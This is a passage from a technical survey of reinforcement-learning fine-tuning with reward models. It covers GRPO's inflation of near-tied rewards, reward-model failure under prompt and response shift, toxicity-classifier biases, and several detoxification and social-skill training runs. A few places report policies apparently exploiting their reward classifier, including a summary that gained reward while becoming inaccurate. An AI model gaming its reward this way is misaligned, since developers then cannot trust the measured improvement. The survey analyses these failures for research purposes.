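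Group normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. With $\beta=0.04$, the formula for the ideal policy lets a reward gap of 0.002 change the odds between two responses by about 5%. Dividing that gap by a standard deviation of 0.0007 raises it to 2.8, and the formula would then allow the odds to change by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. The policy won't get that far, because the standard deviation changes as the policy does, but the penalty no longer prevents the policy from being optimised for very small reward differences.

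An occasional toxic answer does not solve the problem. Bay and Yearick give the chance that all $G$ responses get the same right-or-wrong mark as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a response is right. If one answer in a thousand is toxic and groups have eight responses, about 99.2% of groups contain no toxic answer. GRPO would make full-sized updates on roughly 124 near-tied groups for every group that contains one. If the toxic answer scores 0.5 and the others 0.996, its advantage is −2.6, only somewhat larger than is typical in a near-tied group. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, its advantage would be −0.43, compared with a few thousandths in the near-tied groups.

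In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with reward models that gave almost the same score to similar pictures. The scores kept rising, but the pictures became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another. On a test of how well the pictures matched their descriptions, the generator scored 61.3 points before training and 58.8 after training with the reward model that favoured saturated colours. The researchers attribute this to an "illusory advantage", which arises when group normalisation inflates tiny score gaps.

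*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a language model trained to recommend items, with a reward based on the share of people who had named an item. An item named by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40, though the paper treats this 40-fold inflation as a worst case. One run diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. A different model with an added control on length trained normally.

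### How well the remedies work

Implementations of GRPO usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In code that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) examines, the constant is $10^{-6}$, which changes the advantages in the near-tied group only from 1.414 to 1.412. A constant that small would matter only if the rewards differed by about a millionth or less. A constant of 0.01 would reduce the near-tied group's advantages to 0.09 and leave the spread-out group almost unchanged, as the table shows. The right constant depends on the classifier's typical error, so a developer would have to measure that error first.

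A more direct remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), also removes a division by response length. They used right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics questions and objected that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. Without that division, the advantages are the raw differences in the table, and the spread-out group counts a few hundred times as much as the near-tied one. Bay and Yearick show that these advantages match those of RLOO, the method in the 2025 reward-model experiments, up to a constant factor. Dr. GRPO therefore also learns slowly when reward variance is low.

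The benefit seems to depend on the kind of reward. On grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found gains of 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, no larger than the difference between repeated runs. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested a model that forecasts events, with a continuous reward for accurate probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts increasingly extreme and less reliable. Removing the division helped, but it did not significantly change how often the top forecast was right.

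Even Dr. GRPO relies on some prompts in the batch having a real spread of scores. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Razin and colleagues point out that this does not restore a low-variance prompt's influence, because the other prompts still outweigh it. But if nearly every prompt is a harmless social question, few others outweigh it, and Adam will largely undo the reduction in gradient size. A KL penalty limits the damage, since Adam enlarges the penalty's gradient by the same factor. Without one, tiny differences in classifier scores can again produce full-sized updates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which kept training stable in the recommendation experiments, has the same weakness.

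*DAPO* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps the division but discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. When the developers added this step to their other changes, the score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 42 to 50. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, the step held back later improvement and added more than 25% to the computing time. If the reward were a toxicity score, discarding only exact ties would remove almost no groups. The near-tied group contains three different rewards, so it would pass the filter and keep its advantages of ±1.4.

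Filtering out near-ties requires a threshold or a ranking. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues kept the prompts with the highest reward variance at each step. Adding this filter to DAPO, which discards exact ties, raised the best success rate on a box-pushing puzzle with finely graded rewards from 16.2% to 21.3%. DAPO's own filter had evidently left in some unhelpful groups of responses.

Developers can also change the reward so that near-ties become exact ties. If scores of at least 0.5 count as 1 and lower scores count as 0, the near-tied group gets four equal rewards and no update, while the spread-out group gets advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The drawback is that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become rewards of 0 and 1.

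Comparing responses in pairs has the opposite effect. *Pref-GRPO* replaces each picture's score with the share of comparisons it wins, and Wang and colleagues report 69.5 points on the description test, compared with 63.6 for the best ordinary reward. Pref-GRPO also used a different reward model, so the gain may not all come from avoiding inflated gaps. For toxicity, pairwise comparison could make matters worse. If the judge has to choose a winner each time, four equally polite responses can get win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO will treat them as clearly different.

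If a developer reliably discards near-ties, about one group in 125 remains in the example with one toxic answer in a thousand. The policy would have to generate roughly 1,000 responses for every usable group. Prompts that provoke rude answers more often would lower that number.

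## Does the reward still measure its construct on prompts it was not built for?

A developer can get more varied rewards by choosing prompts that provoke rude answers, but the variation only helps if the classifier scores those answers correctly. Any trained reward can be less accurate on text unlike its training data. Reward models often work well on new prompts, and even in another language, but their accuracy can fall to chance when the qualities that make a response good differ from those in the training data.

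### Prompt shift and response shift

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that response shift can occur without prompt shift, for instance when a newer model answers the same prompts. A mismatched run seldom involves prompt shift alone, because new prompts usually bring new kinds of response.

RL also causes response shift on familiar prompts, because people label responses from earlier models and training then changes which responses the policy produces. Suppose one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output and scores 1.0, while everything else scores 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy produces it about 13% of the time. A set of 10,000 labelled responses from the reference model would contain about ten of this kind, so the reward model has little data on whether they deserve the high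 score. Training makes them more common even if they don't.

### Controlled tests of each shift

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the two shifts separately. Their reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, was trained on English texts and summaries to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured how often the model still picked the preferred summary. They also measured its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right.

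| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell about three times as much when the responses changed as when the prompts changed. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. With moderate changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the reward model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too. A policy changes gradually during RL, so its new responses are more likely to resemble the moderate case, in which the reward model's confidence is least reliable.

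The reward model's scores were only a weak signal of a shift. A detection method based on those scores rated a translated summary as more unusual than an English one about 73% of the time, and a translated text as more unusual than an English one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two reward models can also be about equally accurate on familiar data but differ on new data. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that produces the score. An implicit one comes from rearranging the formula for the ideal policy to give the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Any model trained with Direct Preference Optimization is therefore also a reward model. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training source,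 the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in more than 90%. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to how much each kind of model depends on exact wording. When an explicit model learns to prefer one response, it also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which often have similar meanings. An implicit model's score is built from the probabilities of particular words. Making "yes" more probable makes "certainly" less probable in the same position, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, and both were always right on the original wording.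 On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

They then trained reward models on general chat or on mathematics, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
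| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did better than the explicit ones when moved from chat to mathematics and code, so neither kind always generalises better. The last row matters most for a mismatched run. Reward models that ranked mathematical solutions almost perfectly did about as well as chance on chat and code, and a developer could not have predicted this from their accuracy on mathematics.

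### How a reward model can ignore the prompt

LeVine and colleagues also found that the reward model's accuracy fell surprisingly little when they replaced the text to be summarised with random words. A reward model that stays this accurate on strange prompts may not be using the prompts much.

The usual training data makes this possible. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from the responses alone, for instance by preferring the more fluent one. It needs the prompt only for pairs whose ranking would reverse under a different prompt, and ordinary datasets may contain few of those.

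In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test called Contrast Instructions from such pairs. They took similar prompts with different answers from datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. One prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The reward model scores both answers against one of the prompts, and the matching answer should score higher. A reward model that ignored the prompt would score the same answer higher for both prompts, so it would be right for only one of them and its accuracy would be 50%.

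Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, averaged 53.6%. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached 82.8%. Two techniques for improving consistency, one of which replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, raised the models' average to only 57.3%. Policies trained with the more consistent reward models did give more useful responses.

In the second part of the test, the reward model scores one answer paired with each of the two prompts, and the matching prompt should get the higher score. The models averaged 49.4% and people 81.7%. This result is less worrying for RL, which never compares scores across prompts. A reward model could fail this part completely and still correctly rank every group of responses to the same prompt.

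The best answer to a social question depends heavily on the prompt. Laughing it off may be a good reaction to a friend's teasing but a poor one to public humiliation by a manager. This dependence is especially strong in Social IQa, where many wrong answers are right answers to another question about the same situation. If the question is what Alex needed to do before she spilled the food, "cook dinner" is a good answer and "mop up" is a bad one. If the question is what she will do next, "mop up" is the better answer. A reward model that scores answers without using the question can't tell which one is right, even if it has learned a lot about how people behave.

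These tests of shifted and contrasting prompts used models that are now old and small. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to the same request, varying qualities such as formality and length. For each response, they then generated a prompt that made it the best of the four. When the request was to define armed robbery, they paired a terse, formal response with a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a community workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, with every prompt in three phrasings.

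A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way each time, so it would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best of 24 reward models got 70.0% of pairs right, and the highest score for picking the best response was 49.3%. Newer reward models do use the prompt, but they often miss what it asks for, even when the request is stated directly. Explicit reward models also keep their advantage over implicit ones. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family got 62.7% of pairs right, compared with 55.4% for its implicit counterpart.

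Size alone did not solve the problem. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model from 2025, picked the best response 49.3% of the time when asked to rank all four, but it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time. An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the best response almost as often (49.2%) and was consistent 58% of the time. High consistency is not enough to make a reward model good, though, because a model whose rankings did not depend on the prompt would score 100%.

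*RMGAP* tests style and holds correctness fixed, so a high score would not show that a reward model can judge social reasoning. Stronger judges are now available and may do better than those in the study. Zhou and Li did not train any policies with the reward models, and they caution that better benchmark scores may not lead to better policies.

### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how misleading the measured result of a run can be. Let $\hat J$ be the value of the training objective measured with the reward model on $n$ prompts, with $K$ responses to each, and let $J^\star$ be its true value under the reward that the developer intended. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

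$$|\hat J-J^\star|\;\le\;\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}\;+\;\underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell-\ell^{\tau}|}_{\text{KL clipping}}$$

The sampling term reflects the limited number of prompts and responses. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses to each and 95% confidence, it is about 0.06 times the factor in front. More responses per prompt shrink only the second part of the term, so they can't make up for having too few prompts.

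The KL clipping term comes from a common way to keep training stable. Training programs estimate the KL penalty from $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each sampled response, and some clip $\ell$ at $\pm\tau$, which gives $\ell^\tau$. Clipping changes the objective, so collecting more data doesn't remove this error.

In the reward shift term, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from, and $C$ measures how far the run has moved from that data. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for the prompts and a factor for the policy. The prompt factor is

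$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}}$$

where $q(x)$ is a prompt's share of the reward model's training data and $p(x)$ its share of the prompts on which the policy is evaluated. The policy factor has the same form, with the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each response, and takes the worst prompt.

Suppose social questions made up 1% of the reward model's training prompts and make up half of the prompts in the run, while the mix within social questions and within the other prompts stays the same. The prompt factor is then about 5. If the policy has also moved as in the earlier example, with a rare kind of response growing from 0.1% to 13% on every prompt, the policy factor is about 4.2 and the product about 21. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on familiar data could then be wrong by up to 2.1 on average, according to the bound. Rewards only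 run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 2.1 gives no information about the error. The formula is more useful for showing that the effects of the two shifts multiply than for predicting the size of an error.

The bound also omits much of what matters in a mismatched run. If the reward model's training data contained no social questions, $C$ is infinite and the bound does not apply. Computing $L$ requires the true reward, which pairwise comparisons don't provide. The bound concerns the average value of the objective, whereas the policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. An error that adds 0.2 to every response to a prompt counts in full towards $L$ but does not harm learning. An error of 0.002 barely affects $L$, but it can determine which responses GRPO reinforces when a group's rewards are nearly tied. The true reward in the formula is whatever the developer set out to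 measure, so the bound can't be used to detect a construct mismatch.

### What a toxicity classifier measures in an answer

Toxicity classifiers learn from people's ratings of online comments. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained theirs on Jigsaw's 2019 dataset of 1,804,874 comments from the Civil Comments platform. Each comment's label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. The label measures agreement more than severity, so a mild insult that every rater recognises can get a higher value than a vicious remark that half of them miss.

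Faal and colleagues counted 144,334 comments with a label of at least 0.5 as toxic and 1,264,764 with a label of exactly zero as non-toxic. They left the remaining comments, roughly 396,000 or about 22% of the dataset, out of this part of the training. Some raters found these comments toxic but most did not, as might happen with mild sarcasm or impatience. Rudeness in a chat model's answers to social questions is likely to be of this kind.

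Most answers will be milder still. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model respond to 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection made for studying toxicity. They scored the responses with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Even on these prompts, most scores were low, with a long tail of high ones. Scores on questions about spilled food should be more tightly bunched near zero.

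The training labels don't rank harmless comments, because every comment that no rater called toxic is labeled zero, whether it is warm or neutral. If a classifier scores one harmless answer 0.003 and another 0.005, the difference comes from other features it learned, such as length or topic. GRPO can turn that difference into a full-sized update.

Chen and colleagues showed how unstable the order can be by retraining Detoxify on only the most and least toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset and comparing its scores with the original's. The most heavily altered version still scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 86% of the time, compared with 97% for the original. But the rank correlation between the two versions' scores for the Llama responses was only 0.57. A classifier's published accuracy mostly reflects how well it separates toxic comments from harmless ones, while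 a policy that is already polite learns from how the classifier orders harmless answers, which is a harder task.

Some errors are systematic. Faal and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers have high false-positive rates for text that mentions frequently attacked groups, such as Muslim, Jewish or Black people. Many abusive comments mention these groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. Suppose a social question asks why Omar turned down a glass of wine, and the situation makes clear that he is a practising Muslim. "Because he is Muslim and doesn't drink" is the better answer, but a biased classifier may score "Because he wasn't thirsty" as less toxic. RL would then train the policy to avoid mentioning the group, even when the correct explanation depends on it.

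To reduce this bias, Faal and colleagues trained one network on six tasks at once: detecting toxicity, identifying its type, and identifying any gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation mentioned. The idea is that a network that has to recognise identities separately is less likely to confuse them with toxicity. When they used it as a reward for GPT-2, the model's text became less toxic on prompts about gender, race and religion. But they measured this with Perspective API, which is also a toxicity classifier. Low toxicity on such prompts also doesn't prove that the policy still writes about these groups as readily as before.

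Answers that report abuse raise a similar problem. If the question is why Jo left the party in tears, the right answer may be "Because Sam called her a fat idiot in front of everyone." Jigsaw defines toxicity as a property of a rude comment, and this answer is a sympathetic report of one. A classifier that penalizes the insult will still give a better score to "Because she was tired." Chen and colleagues note that text that scores 0.85 might be unacceptable in a workplace conversation and acceptable in historical research. Social questions often involve quarrels, insults and exclusion, so they call for such reports more often than most prompts do. The size of the effect will differ between classifiers, and a developer can measure it by comparing the scores of answers that quote an insult with those of answers that deliver one.

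Giving the classifier the prompt as well as the response introduces new errors. A classifier trained on single comments has not learned how a question and an answer relate, so the combined text is unlike its training data. An insult in the prompt can also dominate the score. A polite answer and a rude one might score 0.02 and 0.45 on their own, but 0.93 and 0.96 with the prompt attached. Wu, Hu and colleagues scored the response alone, as did Chen and colleagues. This keeps the user's words from affecting the policy's score, but it misses cruelty that depends on the question. To catch that, a developer needs a reward model trained on prompts and responses together, and would still have to check that the model uses the prompt.

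### When reward models transfer well

Some shifts do little harm. Translating the texts lowered the summary model's score by two percentage points, and explicit reward models trained on one mathematics dataset ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly on another. In these cases, the features that make a response good stay the same and only their context changes. Similarly, a toxicity classifier may well still recognize plain insults in answers about Alex, since an insult in a short answer looks much like one in a news comment.

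Training can also make transfer more likely. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method for developers who have labelled comparisons in one domain and only unlabelled text in another. Its reward model has two outputs on top of a shared language model. One is the reward, trained on the labelled comparisons, and the other is a critic, trained to tell the two domains apart. Training adjusts the shared model to make the critic fail, so the reward has to rely on features that look alike in both domains.

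| Transfer | Labels from first domain only | DIAL | Labels from second domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal text to noisy internet posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives rank correlation with human scores. Across languages, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. Going from fragments to essays, it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method did slightly better. A whole essay can be good in ways a fragment can't, such as the order of its arguments, and the labels for fragments contain no information about these qualities.

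The theory behind DIAL has the same limit, since it assumes that a single true reward applies in both domains. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old one plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two. This distance is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and it can be finite even when the domains have no text in common. The proof therefore covers cases where $C$ in the other bound is infinite.

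Matching the domains can also go wrong. In a toy task, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods. Reward models trained on lists of four fruits and one other food learned to pick whatever was not a fruit, and often did no better than chance on lists of other foods. DIAL learned the intended rule. But the researchers point out that if the first domain has a vegetable among fruits and the second has a fruit among vegetables, DIAL could match the odd items to the wrong group and keep the rule "not fruit".

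The method can also reduce response shift during RL. After each round of PPO, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's latest responses as the new domain and adapted the reward model to them without new labels. On questions that sound dangerous, some of which are harmless, the policy learned when to answer and when to refuse faster than a policy trained with a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out questions. A developer could adapt a toxicity classifier to answers about social situations in the same way. This might help it recognise rudeness in those answers, but its labels would still come from people who judged whether comments were toxic, not whether an answer about Alex made sense.

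## What have training runs with toxicity and social rewards shown?

Searches of the research on toxicity rewards and on training for social reasoning found no controlled study of the running example, in which a toxicity reward scores answers to social-reasoning questions. The closest documented case is a 2023 course exercise that used a toxicity reward on summaries of everyday conversations. Other developers have either used the same toxicity classifier with prompts that provoke toxic text or trained models on social tasks with a reward for doing them well.

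### Everyday dialogues with a hate-speech reward

In an exercise from a DeepLearning.AI course on language models, students use PPO to make summaries by FLAN-T5 less toxic. FLAN-T5 is a Google model with about 250 million parameters that can already summarise conversations. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernando, 2023) reports a complete run. The prompts were conversations about topics such as missing luggage, a toy car and the way to a bakery. The reward came from Meta's hate-speech classifier, which computes two raw scores, or logits, for a text, one for "hate" and one for "not hate". The run used the "not hate" logit.

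Training lasted ten PPO steps of 16 dialogues each, so the policy learned from only 160 summaries. Fernando measured toxicity as the classifier's probability of "hate". The average over 11 test dialogues rose from 0.030 before training to 0.043 afterwards, with standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.066.

This rise of 0.014 is within noise. If the two sets of scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.022, so the rise is only 0.6 standard errors, well below the common threshold of two. Both tests used the same dialogues, which could make the comparison more precise, but the rise would still be at most about 1.4 standard errors. This limit follows from the two standard deviations, which imply that the changes on individual dialogues have a standard deviation of at least 0.032.

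Another user, slopez, got the opposite result, reporting in *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* on the course forum that mean toxicity fell by 10%. But slopez saw no real improvement in the summaries and suspected that the model had only learned to exploit the classifier. If the starting score and the number of test dialogues were similar to Fernando's, the fall was about 0.003, or a fifth of a standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

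Fernando also scored one summary of each of 20 dialogues before training and one after. The reward rose for 8 dialogues and fell for 12. The largest rise, from 0.56 to 1.39, was for an argument about smoking in which one person complains that the room smells like an ashtray. The original summary contained a garbled mention of rape. The new one wrongly had the speaker thinking that the other person smells like an ashtray, but the reward did not depend on whether the summary was accurate.

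The training may have had so little effect because it lasted only ten steps. Summaries of polite conversations are also seldom hateful, so the rewards may have contained little information about toxicity.

The classifier also scored the dialogue together with the summary, both during training and in the test. The dialogue could be up to 1,000 characters long and the summary was a sentence or two, so the policy wrote only a small part of the text that determined its reward. Before training, the smoking argument scored 0.56 and a discussion of a contract scored 3.15, a much larger gap than any gain from training. GRPO would remove most of such a gap by comparing several summaries of the same dialogue, but this run generated only one per dialogue. Its PPO baseline came from a newly added network that had only ten steps to learn how the dialogues differed. A summary could therefore get a positive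 advantage just because the people in the dialogue were friendly.

The published code also appears to contain an error. It takes the first entry in a list of the two logits as the "not hate" score, but the list puts the larger logit first. In Fernando's check of the classifier, a sentence that called a film "terrible, dumb and stupid" had a "hate" logit of 0.37 and a "not hate" logit of −0.69. The training code would give this sentence a reward of 0.37, and text with a higher "hate" logit would get a higher reward. The error probably made little difference here, because the "not hate" logit is almost always larger for mild conversations. On prompts that often led to hateful text, it could have trained the policy to produce more of it.

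### The same classifier on toxic prompts

The same classifier supplies the reward in Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a worked example from the company's documentation for its RL software. The policy continues sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. On a sample of these prompts, small models wrote little that the classifier scored as toxic. GPT-Neo 125M, the most toxic of the four that the developers tried, had an average score of only 0.020. To get "more learning signal", the developers kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3.

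They also compared several forms of the reward and found that training went most smoothly with the raw logit. Probabilities barely differ between harmless texts. For example, "not hate" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but the gap between the "not hate" and "hate" logits is 2.3 larger for the second text. Logits therefore spread out the rewards for polite text, although the extra spread may not reflect real differences in toxicity.

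The developers tested the trained models by having each one continue 400 toxic comments from a Wikipedia dataset for 30 tokens, then averaging the toxicity scores. The last column below divides the change by its standard error, assuming the scores before and after training are independent.

| Model | Before (standard deviation) | After (standard deviation) | Change | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
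| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 (0.300) | 0.115 (0.251) | −0.048 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 (0.318) | 0.092 (0.210) | −0.097 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 (0.303) | 0.151 (0.280) | −0.019 | 0.9 |

The toxicity of the 2.7B model fell by about half, far more than sampling error can explain. The smallest model's fall is probably real too, but the 6B model's could easily be chance. If the developers used the same 400 comments before and after training, the true standard error could be smaller, but the two sets of scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 for the 6B model's change to reach two standard errors. Hugging Face found the largest models hard to train and froze some of their layers to save memory, which may have limited what the 6B model could learn.

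These standard errors don't cover variation between training runs. The table has one trained model of each size, and the developers chose the ones they considered their best, so a typical run might do worse.

It is tempting to conclude that the toxic prompts made the difference between the two exercises. That would fit the theory, since a reward needs to vary before a policy can learn from it. But much else differed as well:

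| | Course exercise | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everyday dialogues | Sentence openings with toxicity above 0.3 |
| Task | Summarise | Continue the text |
| Model | FLAN-T5, already trained to summarise | GPT-Neo and GPT-J, not trained to follow instructions |
| Parameters trained | 1.4% | All except the frozen layers |
| Text scored in the test | Dialogue and summary | New text only |
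| Number of test prompts | 11 | 400 |
| Toxicity before training | 0.03 | 0.16 to 0.19 |

Any of these could have contributed. Toxicity in the course exercise started at 0.03, so it could not fall much, and a test on 11 dialogues would detect only a large change. Hugging Face does not report a run on unfiltered prompts, which would have isolated the effect of its filter. To measure the effect of the prompts, a developer would have to train the same model with the same reward and number of steps, changing only the prompts.

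### Later toxicity runs

Researchers still use the Hugging Face recipe. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of how training examples influence an RL run, repeats it with GPT-Neo 2.7B, the same reward classifier and the same threshold of 0.3. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) also combines this classifier with RealToxicityPrompts, and tests the policy on 500 held-out prompts after every PPO step. With a measurement at every step instead of only two, a reader can see whether a fall in toxicity is larger than the usual fluctuation between steps.

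Both studies measure the results with a second classifier, which makes it harder for a policy to look better by exploiting quirks of the first. The second classifier comes from DaNLP, a Danish-language toolkit, so it is unclear how well it recognises toxic English. *Dr. Post-Training* follows Hugging Face in using it, so the scores in the Hugging Face table may have the same weakness.

The strongest toxicity result comes from Wu and colleagues, whose 2023 work supplied the reward in the running example. They trained GPT-2 large on RealToxicityPrompts with two versions of the reward. One scored the whole text at the end. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before the sentence minus its score after, so a sentence that made the text more toxic got a negative reward.

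| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Each toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

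The two rewards rank complete texts in the same order, because when the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text. They differ only in when the policy gets its reward, and so in which sentence is penalized for toxicity. Changing the timing alone reduced toxicity by a further 0.05 and almost eliminated the loss of fluency. Even when the prompts suit the reward, the results depend heavily on how precisely the reward identifies what to change. However, Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

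In *Text Detoxification* (2025), the prompts are toxic texts for the policy to rewrite. The GRPO reward is a weighted sum of a score for removing the toxicity and a score for keeping the meaning, which the course exercise did not score. A polite rewrite that changes what the writer meant therefore loses reward, whereas the summary about the ashtray lost none for being wrong.

### Rewards for social success

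The opposite approach is to keep the social prompts and change the reward. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on conversations in which each has a private goal, such as getting a favour from a friend. After every turn, a reward model writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal and care for the relationship, and checks how many the turn meets. Another reward at the end scores the conversation's outcome.

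In one test conversation, the model plays Ethan, who has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without harming their rapport. The untrained model politely agreed with everything Benjamin said, including his proposal for a time limit, and got a goal score of 0. The trained model suggested a timer, agreed with Benjamin on 90 seconds and got a goal score of 1. The effect on the relationship was the same in both conversations. A toxicity classifier would probably have given them nearly the same score, because neither was rude.

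Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. The average gain was 9.6 points on one of them, AgentSense, which uses scenarios from film and television scripts that are unlike those used in training. More than half of that gain came from one model, Gemma-3-4B, which improved from 46.3% to 68.1%. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was already at 86.0%, gained only 1.2 points. Language models judged the results, but their scores correlated with human ratings at over 0.9 on a sample of 100 conversations.

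A second system with the same name shows that social skill does not improve as a single ability. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to negotiate for a user. They trained a separate copy on each of six tasks, such as haggling over a price, dividing supplies and scheduling a meeting, and tested every copy on all six. The reward measured how good the final deal was for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

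Training on Craigslist, a task about haggling over second-hand goods, raised the score on Marketplace, another haggling task, from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But training on the scheduling task made the model better at scheduling while lowering its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17 and its score for negotiating a job contract from 0.48 to 0.31, although each reward measured success at its own task.

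Hua and colleagues had the model imitate examples before RL on both haggling tasks, so the two large gains between those tasks did not come from RL alone. Without this step, RL failed to teach the model to haggle on Craigslist, because the untrained model opened below its target price in only 3% of negotiations. After training, it did so in 78%.

### Learning to answer questions about beliefs

Most research on RL for social reasoning uses questions with a known answer, so the reward can be based on whether the model answers correctly. Many of these questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. A second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally will look, and higher-order questions add more layers of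 belief.

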